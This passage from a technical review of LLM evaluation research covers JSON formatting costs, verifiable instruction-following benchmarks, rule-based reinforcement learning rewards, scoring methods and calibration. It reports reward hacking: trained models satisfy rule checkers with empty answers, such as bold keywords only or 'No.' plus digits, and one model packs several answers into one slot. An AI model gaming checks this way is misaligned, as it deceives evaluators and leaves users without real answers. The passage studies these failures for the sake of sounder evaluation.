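| Lee and colleagues | Six open (3 to 32 billion parameters), four closed | Competition mathematics, science, logic puzzles | JSON, XML, Markdown, LaTeX | Yes |
| Verma | Three open (8 to 20 billion) | Grade-school mathematics | JSON | Yes |
| Fan | Closed only | Competition mathematics, with easier tasks for comparison | JSON, XML | No |

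Comparing similar cases removes some of the conflict. The case in Lee and colleagues' results closest to Verma's is JSON mathematics, where the decoder mattered more than it did on average across all tasks and formats. There, the request lowered the six open models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and the decoder lowered them by another 4.3. For SmolLM3 3B, the decoder alone lowered the score by 10.9 points. The request still had the larger effect on average, but the gap was much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

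Qwen3-8B's results in the two studies suggest that problem difficulty also matters. On Lee and colleagues' competition problems, the JSON request lowered its score by 9.1 points and the decoder lowered it by 6.5. On Verma's grade-school problems, the request raised its score and the decoder lowered it by 1.2 points. Fan also found that JSON changed GSM8K scores by no more than 4 points for all four models tested.

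Scoring may account for part of the apparent benefit of requesting JSON. Elsewhere in the same book, Verma extracted final answers from the same free-text Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K in three ways, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. An answer in a named JSON field is easier to find, so a format request can raise the score without helping the model solve more problems. Scoring can also make a format request look more harmful than it is. Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.1 points on their competition problems when they used fixed extraction rules, but only 6.6 when a judge model compared the answers.

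None of this accounts for the 25 points Llama lost to the decoder on easy problems. The constraint may have removed the room for reasoning. A model that is only asked for JSON can write out its working before the object. A strict JSON grammar requires the response to begin with the object, so any working has to go inside a field. Lee and colleagues' schemas had a field for reasoning, and leaving one out can lower scores sharply. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text, 17.0% with a schema that held only the answer, and 58.7% with a single reasoning field added. Comparing the length of Llama's responses with and without the constraint would show whether something similar happened there.

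### What the capacity explanation can and can't explain

Two of the studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and got very different results. Lee and colleagues found a gain of about 1 point when they requested JSON on competition mathematics, whereas Fan found a loss of 36 points. Fan limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrank to 4.7 points. With a simpler schema, Haiku did slightly better than in free text. Most of the 36-point loss therefore came from the long schema and the low token limit.

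The GPT-4o mini results are much better evidence for Fan's view, since none of the model's responses reached the limit and raising it hardly helped. When Fan used a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the schema (the known values, the approach and a check of each step) without any JSON, the model scored 53.7%, so about 9 of the 28 points it lost came from the more detailed instructions and about 19 from the format. Its score also fell as the schema grew, from 58.3% with a single reasoning field to 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full nested schema.

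"Capacity" is harder to define. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text, so accuracy doesn't explain why only Haiku's performance dropped. On problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665, which Fan takes as a sign that Sonnet had more spare capacity. But the token limit explains most of Haiku's loss without any competition between reasoning and formatting. Sonnet's immunity is also less certain than it first appears, because when Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change in how Anthropic served the model, which is possible but difficult to check from outside.

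Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could easily be chance (p = 0.092). This evidence is too weak to show that the strongest models lose accuracy in JSON, but it is a reason not to assume they never do.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

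If models lose accuracy because they have to reason and format at the same time, separating the two should recover it. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways on the open models. In the two-pass method, the model answers in free text and then converts that answer to the required format in a second call. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with single-pass formatting and fell significantly in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model reason in a hidden section before it wrote the structured answer gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but made results significantly worse in 11 comparisons. On writing tasks in LaTeX, the two-pass method recovered part of the lost quality, and hidden reasoning did not reliably help.

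The two-pass scores sometimes exceeded the free-text scores they were supposed to restore. OLMo 3.1 32B, for example, scored 8 points higher on graduate-level science questions. Reformatting alone can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, so either the second call did some of the solving or the scorer had missed some correct answers in the free text. Either could also explain part of the average gain.

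Fan had the models reason first and then write the JSON in the same response. This recovered 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Raising the token limit without changing the prompt helped Haiku about as much, so the result is only informative for GPT-4o mini. When forced to reply with only a function call, GPT-4o mini wrote no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

A reasoning field inside the schema uses less compute than a second call, and it produced the large gains in Lin's experiment, but those gains were relative to giving a label straight away. Lee and colleagues' schemas already included such a field, and the open models still did worse than in free text. The models seem to have used the field sparingly. In about 110,000 paired responses, 71% of the structured ones were shorter than their free-text counterparts, with a median difference of 162 tokens,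 and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. By contrast, the length of the hidden reasoning depended mainly on the question and very little on the format required afterwards.

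## Following rules about wording and the cost to the answer

A decoder can enforce a JSON schema, but most other rules about form depend on the model to follow them. A user might ask for at most 200 words, or for an answer without commas. Researchers call such rules verifiable instructions when a short program can check whether a response obeys them. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the question.

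Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the best-known test of this kind, IFEval. It contains 541 prompts and 25 types of rule, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the response as written, while loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after its asterisks, first line or last line are removed. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 obeyed every rule in 76.9% of the prompts and PaLM 2 S in 43.1%. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and any short reply obeys that rule even if it names the wrong person.

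### From familiar rules to new ones

By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench to test whether this skill extended to other rules (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). They collected rules that users had tried with language models, wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying, and kept 58 that a program could check. One rule requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They attached most of the rules to unreleased user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had people check that each rule suited its request.

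Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the 25 familiar types of rule. But they also chose IFBench's new rules to be challenging, so some of the gap must come from difficulty.

Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Adding more IFEval rules to the training data improved IFEval scores but made little difference on IFBench. Models also did worse when the numbers in the training rules came from a different range than those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range itself, and often better. The models had evidently learned something about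 particular rules and numbers as well as a general habit of following rules.

### The same rule in different words

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, turned each IFEval prompt into a set of ten related prompts by rephrasing it, adding a compatible formatting request, or changing the rule's values or the task. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval but passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of the sets. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%.

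Any model that sometimes fails a prompt will score lower when it has to pass all ten. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9%, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual rate was higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain sets. Rewording was also the mildest change. GPT-5 passed all four prompts in 90.4% of sets when the variants were rephrasings, and in 86.5% when they had an extra formatting request.

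In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by changing nothing else. They gave 13 models 100 short tasks, each requiring an exact word count, and compared average scores. The figures below exclude two Gemini models that had technical problems.

| Wording of the rule | Responses with the exact count |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
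| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

Two of the negative forms did about as well as the positive one, so negative wording can't be the whole explanation. In a comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered the score from 54.9% to 36.7%. For a rule requiring valid JSON, the "avoid" wording did best. When five people judged what the word-count rules meant, at least 90% of their judgements for each form were "exactly N words." The models' scores therefore varied between wordings that people mostly took to mean the same thing.

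Wording also changed how the models ranked. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.8 in first place, and 24.1% of the model pairs with a clear order reversed order. A benchmark with one wording per rule measures a model's familiarity with that wording as well as its ability to follow the rule.

### Rewarding obedience alone

Because a program can check these rules, it can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on requests with up to six rules and rewarded each response for the rules it satisfied. They used the 25 rules from IFEval and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before and after this training. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare answers to general requests, and GSM8K tests mathematics.

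| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rules | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Reward for rules only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Reward for rules and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported |

The large gain on IFBench shows that the model learned something that applied to unfamiliar rules, but its answers to general requests got worse. When GPT-4.1 rated responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts without seeing the rules, it also favored those of the model from before the training. In one extreme case, a trained model was given a shop's pricing problem with a minimum length and a list of required keywords. It only repeated the keywords in bold, because the reward did not depend on solving the problem.

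The last row of the table comes from training with a combined reward. A response that obeyed at least one rule gained an extra point if a separate reward model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. This protected general quality but lost most of the improvement on IFBench. A model trained from the Qwen2.5 7B base model shows even more clearly that obeying rules is a separate skill. It scored 53.7 on IFBench but only 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which Pyatkin and colleagues attribute to its lack of other post-training.

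The problem also occurs in large models. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested frontier models on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well each response answered the request. Models that obeyed more rules tended to give worse answers, although all of them answered well without the rules. On one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating fell from 9.33 out of 10 to 2.00 when the prompt also required exactly five numbers. The model replied "No." followed by the digits 0 to 4, which earned full marks from the checking program.

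Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody can write a good summary in which every word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Yoon and colleagues explain the rest with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a rule $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The first term on the right measures whether the response obeys the rule, the second measures how well it fits the request, and the third doesn't depend on the response. A reward from the checking program covers only the first term. Simply adding the second term to the reward led models to write repetitive text, which is easy to predict but useless.

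Their method, CALIF, therefore gives a small bonus to an obedient response only if its likelihood given the request alone lies between two limits. The limits come from the untrained model's own responses with and without the rule. A response above the upper limit earns nothing. Across five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Average on IFBench | Rules obeyed | Quality of the answer, out of 10 |
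|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Reward for rules only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept less than half of the gain in obedience but avoided the loss of quality. Separate averages for obedience and quality don't show how often a response achieves both. If half of a model's responses obey the rule and half are good answers, the share that do both could be anywhere from zero to half. Yoon and colleagues partly address this by measuring quality only on prompts where the model disobeyed the rule before training and obeyed it after. On these prompts, quality fell by 2.05 points with the rule-only reward and by 0.28 with CALIF. The two methods' sets of prompts may differ in difficulty, but the gap is large.

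### What a ban on commas removes

An explanation of photosynthesis doesn't need commas, so a comma ban should harm it much less than an alphabet rule would. *One Token Away from Collapse* tests this with 40 prompts that ask for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions. The researchers added one of eight restrictions to each prompt and generated three responses. A judge model then rated a restricted and an unrestricted response together, in random order, from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

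The table shows how GPT-4o's average rating of three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models and their base versions changed under each restriction. Figures are rounded to the nearest percent.

| Restriction | Llama 3.1 tuned | Llama 3.1 base | Qwen2.5 tuned | Qwen2.5 base | Mistral tuned | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | −31 | −18 | −71 | −2 | −24 | −8 |
| No colons | −28 | −9 | −44 | +4 | −17 | −11 |
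| No semicolons | −26 | −20 | −41 | +7 | −13 | −10 |
| No lists | −17 | +12 | −18 | +16 | −3 | −6 |
| No "the" | −24 | −23 | −51 | +5 | −20 | −24 |
| No "however", "therefore" and similar words | −22 | −3 | −36 | −6 | −16 | +1 |
| No commas or colons | −32 | −14 | −71 | +6 | −35 | −15 |
| No commas or lists | −27 | +17 | −51 | +28 | −11 | −16 |
| All eight | −26 | −8 | −48 | +7 | −17 | −11 |

Comprehensiveness ratings fell for four other tuned models: GPT-4o mini (31%), Llama 3.3 70B (35%), OLMo 3 7B (38%) and Qwen3 30B (38%). Greater size therefore did not prevent the drop within the Llama family. The paper's overall range of 14% to 48% includes a lower estimate for Mistral from another judge. Because these percentages describe ratings, a 26% fall doesn't mean a quarter of the content disappeared. None of the models is a current frontier model.

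The tuned Llama model followed the restrictions in 93.7% of its responses and the tuned Qwen model in 95.6%, but Llama's rate was only 65.8% when the rule banned colons. Nearly all of these responses would pass a benchmark like IFEval.

Ten people with graduate-level education in STEM fields rated 960 pairs of responses and found similar losses. Comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, and helpfulness fell by almost the same amounts. Ratings of the information in a response fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of its concision and readability, so the raters weren't just objecting to awkward prose. But they saw each question without its restriction, so they couldn't credit a response for obeying it.

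The researchers also asked GPT-4o to list the factual claims in unrestricted responses and check which ones appeared in the restricted versions. Across eight prompts and three models, 49.8% did. This figure probably overstates the loss, because a model that answers the same question twice will make different claims each time. For example, Mistral's responses under the list ban contained only 59% of the original claims, even though they were slightly longer than the originals in this subset and the judge found them only 3% less comprehensive on the full set of prompts. Comparing two unrestricted responses to the same prompt would show how many claims normally change. Such variation is harder to accept as the explanation for Qwen's figure of 38%, because its restricted responses were also about a quarter of their original length.

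### Whether a short answer is a reasonable reading

Llama's answers shrank from 685 tokens to 297 on average when the prompt banned commas. None of the restrictions required a short answer, but a comma ban might reasonably suggest that the user wants something plain, and some readers might prefer the shorter versions. Qwen's reply about vaccines is harder to defend. It fell from 402 words to 55 when the prompt banned the word "the", and it left out most of the explanation, though the ban was no reason to omit it.

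*One Token Away from Collapse* offers a different explanation, that instruction tuning ties a model's competence to a few familiar templates. On this account, banning a frequent token prevents the model from using those templates, so it gives a minimal answer. Two results in the table don't fit this well. Semicolons are rare in ordinary explanations, yet banning them lowered Qwen's score by 41%. All three tuned models also gave more comprehensive answers when both lists and commas were banned than when only commas were, although banning both removed more of the usual format.

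The prompt that banned lists also included an instruction to write "only in flowing prose paragraphs", which described the kind of answer the user wanted. The tuned models may therefore have responded to what the user seemed to want, as well as to the loss of particular tokens. This would fit Zhan and colleagues' finding that small differences in wording can matter a great deal. This study used only one wording for each restriction.

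The best evidence for the template account comes from a rule against openers such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!". It restricted only the start of the response, but Qwen's answers fell from 448 words to 113 on average and lost 40% of their comprehensiveness. Llama's lost 18%. The researchers think the opener triggers a full, structured answer. But the rule also required the model to start directly with its first substantive sentence, which could suggest that the user wanted a brief reply.

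Constrained decoding could separate the two explanations by blocking commas or openers without mentioning a rule in the prompt. If the answers still became much shorter, the missing tokens would be responsible; otherwise, the models must have been reacting to the instruction.

### Whether base models are a fair control

The researchers attribute the loss to instruction tuning because the base models showed "no systematic degradation". That is true of Qwen's base model, but Mistral's lost comprehensiveness under seven of the eight restrictions, and Llama's under six. Banning "the" hurt both of these base models about as much as it hurt their tuned versions. The overall difference between tuned and base models was 55 points for Qwen, 18 for Llama and only 6 for Mistral, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how the developer tuned the model.

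Base models might also seem robust because they ignore the rule. A base model could treat "Do not use any commas" as one more sentence of the text it was continuing. If it kept using commas, the restriction would probably have little effect on its answer. The paper reports obedience rates only for the tuned Llama and Qwen models, so its results can't rule this out. The base models did react to some prompts, since telling base Llama and Qwen to write in prose paragraphs raised their ratings. A fairer comparison would include only the base responses that obeyed.

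Tuned models also started from higher ratings. Under the restriction, the tuned Llama's average rating fell from 8.89 to 6.59, while the base model's fell from 6.36 to 5.88. The judge rated each response relative to the one it was paired with, so scores from different pairings are only roughly comparable, but the tuned Llama's restricted answers were probably no worse than the base model's unrestricted ones. The restriction removed part of what tuning had added, which is a weaker conclusion than saying that tuning damaged an ability the base model had.

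Tuning doesn't always make a model better at following rules, either. In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026), adding a small component trained on instruction data did not raise a model's overall IFEval score.

### Writing freely first, and predicting length in advance

To test whether the models could write full answers under the restrictions, the researchers let them answer freely and then rewrite the answer to follow the restrictions. JSON experiments have used a similar two-pass method to recover lost accuracy. The test covered ten prompts and two restrictions, no commas and no "the".

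| Share of the original length kept | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction in the original prompt | 49% | 52% | 13% |
| Free answer, then a rewrite | 96% | 91% | 59% |

The models could evidently produce long text under these restrictions, at least with a draft to work from, although Qwen kept only 40% of the length when it had to avoid commas. The researchers call the original loss a planning failure rather than a lack of ability. But editing a finished draft is easier than composing an answer under a restriction, and these figures measure length, not how many claims the answers kept.

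Unlike the original prompts, the second prompt also told the models to keep the answer comprehensive, so some of the recovery may come from that request rather than from the draft. Adding the same request to the original prompts would test this. If the models then wrote full answers in one pass, their earlier short answers would look more like a misreading of what the user wanted than a lack of a plan.

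The other evidence for a planning failure comes from probes. The researchers trained simple linear models to predict the length of a response from the tuned model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had generated anything. For five tuned models, $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that the probe explains, ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. It was generally higher in models that lost more comprehensiveness. For the Llama and Qwen base models, $R^2$ was negative, meaning the probes did worse than always guessing the average length.

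The probe could achieve this just by detecting that the prompt contained a restriction. One third of the prompts had none, and the rest banned either commas or "the". Let $r$ be the share of the original length that a model keeps under a restriction, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of lengths within each group, as a share of the original length. A probe that only separates prompts with a restriction from those without one then reaches

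$$R^2 = \frac{\tfrac{2}{9}(1-r)^2}{\tfrac{2}{9}(1-r)^2 + s^2}$$

If $s$ is 0.15, an assumed value, and $r$ comes from the first row of the table above, this gives 0.88 for Qwen, 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. The measured values were 0.93, 0.75 and 0.51. The link between $R^2$ and the severity of the loss follows largely from the arithmetic, since a bigger drop in length is easier to predict. The same arithmetic would also explain the negative results for base models if the restrictions hardly changed the length of their answers, though those results come from only 30 prompt variants, compared with 120 for the tuned models.

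The probes show that information about length is present before generation starts. To show that the model has planned a particular answer, a probe would have to predict which comma-free answers will be longer when every prompt contains the comma ban.

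## How far a structured answer can be trusted

A letter, a label or a filled field leaves out most of what a reader would use to judge an answer, so the reader has to infer the rest. Any of these inferences can be wrong while the others are right, so each needs a separate check. Someone who finds "B" in a log may assume that the model would also have written B in a conversation, that it chose B because B is true, and that it would choose the same content under another layout. If B has a logged probability of 90%, the reader may also take that as a 90% chance of being right. Readers may make the same assumptions about a label such as "positive", and may also assume that the model took the word to mean what they do. They may assume that a filled JSON field holds a value found in the source, although the schema may have required a value whether or not the source contained one.

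### The scored token and the written answer

Many evaluations record whichever permitted letter is most probable as the first token of the model's reply, without having the model write the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with the answers that six Llama 2 and Mistral chat models actually wrote. On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter, Llama 2 7B's most probable letter differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 34.9% by the first token and 41.0% by the text. For one version of Mistral 7B, the accuracies were almost equal, at 53.2% and 53.6%, but the answers still differed on 10.2% of questions. Either method would therefore give about the same average for that model, but the choice of method matters to anyone who acts on individual answers.

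Some mismatches arose because the model opened with a word like "Sure", and others because it refused to answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, and first-token scoring can't detect refusals. The prompt's layout alone could also shift the first token. When a sample format ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable letter on opinion-survey questions was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable when the prompt changed, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers already agreed.

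The mismatch was smaller in the larger Llama 2 models, and all six models are now old. Guo and colleagues found a more extreme failure in newer models. In their prompt, they quoted a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many out of 100 readers would answer that question correctly with only a short note about the passage. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

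In one case, Qwen3-4B answered the quoted question with "A" before giving its forecast, "50". The scorer used only the probabilities for the first token, where "A" had a probability of nearly 1 and the five numbers together had about 5 in a trillion. It divided each number's probability by that total, as constrained decoding does after masking forbidden tokens, so the resulting forecast looked normal.

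Guo and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the forecasts ranked the cases. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a correct reader gets a higher forecast than one with an incorrect reader, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, it was 0.493. It rose to 0.615 when they started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the next token. The forecasts were still poor as probabilities, since their squared error was slightly worse than that of always forecasting 50%.

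A simple warning sign is the option mass, the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens before any division:

$$\mu = \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $T$ is the set of distinct first tokens. If $\mu$ is below one half, the model will more likely than not begin with a token the scorer ignores. The score can still be informative. Guo and colleagues also tested a confidence estimate in lm-polygraph, a software library. The estimate is the probability a model gives to "True" when prompted to judge whether a proposed answer is true. "True" and "False" together had almost no probability at that position. The library's score did no better than chance at identifying the models' correct answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with an AUC of 0.473, but dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUC to 0.860. The forecasting task had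 already used the same division, and it had not helped there, so the only way to tell whether a score with low option mass is informative is to compare it with known outcomes.

Other failures came from tokenisation. Two models' chat templates left out a final space, so the most probable next token was often the missing space or a line break. In Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so they couldn't be distinguished by first-token scores. These checks require access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

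### Letter or full text, question by question

Evaluators can also score the text of the options instead of their letters. In cloze scoring, the model sees the question without the list of options, and the evaluator computes how probable each option is as a continuation, adjusted for length. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee et al.) compares cloze scoring with letter scoring on its 22 models.

| Benchmark | Letter scoring | Cloze scoring |
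|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag (continue a description) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (fill a gap in a sentence) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

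Under letter scoring, these models do not score far above the 25% they would get by guessing on HellaSwag, but cloze scoring shows that they can usually tell which ending is plausible. On school science questions, they score higher under letter scoring, partly because a "which of the following" question makes little sense without the list. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

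Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier, DeBERTaV3, to choose the format for each question, using labels based on which format the model had answered correctly and more confidently in. Compared with using the better single format for the whole benchmark, this raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, and lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU. A classifier trained on human judgements of which format looked natural did worse than the better single format on nearly every benchmark, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA.

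The gains may come partly from giving the classifier the correct answers. The paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs, alongside the question and options. If this is the index of the correct answer, the classifier could choose letter scoring whenever the letter the model tends to pick is right. WinoGrande has two options per question, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 52.9% there in its better format. Suppose the model always answered A under letter scoring and got 52.9% under cloze scoring. Using letter scoring for every question whose answer is A, and cloze scoring for the rest, would give about 76% without the model understanding the sentences any better. The reported result was 81.2%. Running the classifier without the index would show how much of the gain remains.

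Even a clean version would estimate how often a model can find the answer in a format that suits it. This differs from ordinary performance, because a user or a program normally has to work with one format.

### Right answers without the question

High scores can also mislead because a model may be able to infer the answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag and gave four open models only the options, after a few solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. Llama 2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag.

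In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new lists of options.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
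| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

In HellaSwag, people wrote the true endings and a model wrote the false ones, so a model can learn to recognise the human-written ending. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag meant to remove such flaws. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the clues to the correct answer became stronger than in MMLU. TruthfulQA v2 is a revision made after others showed that the odd option out was often correct.

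These results show that the clues exist, though a model that also sees the question may not use them. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But training on answer letters rewards the use of any clue that predicts the correct letter. An options-only model can reach 87% on HellaSwag, so the 89.3% that Sood and Savelka's smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached after letter training is little evidence that it learned to judge whether an ending fits its description.

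A model can also use some reasoning to choose the right option without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B to guess the question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC items where it chose the right option and had invented a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original. Inferring the question is more impressive than spotting the odd option out, but it still isn't the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

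### Asking openly and matching the answer

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options instead. In answer matching, the tested model answers the question in its own words, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as a reference answer. They compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems, where a program could check the free-form answers exactly. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's π, which corrects for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

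| Grading method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference | 0.98 |

The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different problems as correct. In 85% of the disagreements between ordinary multiple choice and answer matching, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer.

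Mathematical answers are easy to compare. To test automatic grading of answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues had people grade responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Recent models that check a response against a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when models answered without the multiple-choice options, and the best model tested scored 60%. Some models also changed rank, so the choice of format can affect which model a buyer picks.

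A model judge is much less reliable without a reference answer. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini judged without one, more than 80% of their errors were accepting responses that people had marked wrong. A reference removes most of these errors, but the human graders in this study used the same references, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that the references are correct. Kim and Jung found faulty reference answers when they screened MMLU-Pro.

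Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once. This is a realistic worry, because the medical model described earlier learned through reinforcement learning to put several answers in the space for one. A judge's verdict can also be misread. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of the 131 model-judge configurations in OpenCompass, an evaluation package, show the judge a lettered question and then read the first A or B in its reply, so they could mistake the judge's answer to the question for its verdict.

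Answer matching also needs questions that make sense without their answer options and have one definite answer. Fewer than half of the questions in the two benchmarks qualified, and those that did were disproportionately from science and engineering. Translations, summaries and most advice have no single reference answer to match.

### What a single prompt can conceal

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026), Karmakar and Chatterjee audited small open models. Their main results come from ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 examples from each of five benchmarks under five prompts. One prompt was a plain request, and the others reordered the instruction, added three solved examples, changed the output format or left out the instruction.

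On ARC-Challenge, the format change was an instruction to think step by step and give the answer letter on the last line. Average accuracy for the five main models fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. All five scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which is usually a sign that the scorer isn't extracting the answers correctly. The scorer checked for a letter at the start of the response, where the models now wrote words like "Let" or "First". When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy rose to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to each response and forcing the model to output one more letter gave 80.8%.

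They left this prompt out when they measured robustness as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. On SST-2, where models label film reviews as positive or negative, the gap was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice as large. Across the ten models, size did not reliably predict the gap on any benchmark.

DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B had the largest gap, 91.6 points, so its worst accuracy was at most 8.4% on a task where random guessing gets about 50%. This model reasons before it answers, and the test cut off its responses after 32 tokens. The prompts therefore probably affected how often it gave a readable label in time more than how well it classified the reviews. The low accuracy matters to anyone using the model with that limit, whatever its cause, but a longer limit might solve the problem. A tester needs the full responses to distinguish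 unreadable or missing labels from wrong ones, which is why Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend storing them and publishing the scoring rule with the prompt.

### Calibration

A system can make good use of an imperfect model if it knows which answers to doubt. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, compares the accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

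$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
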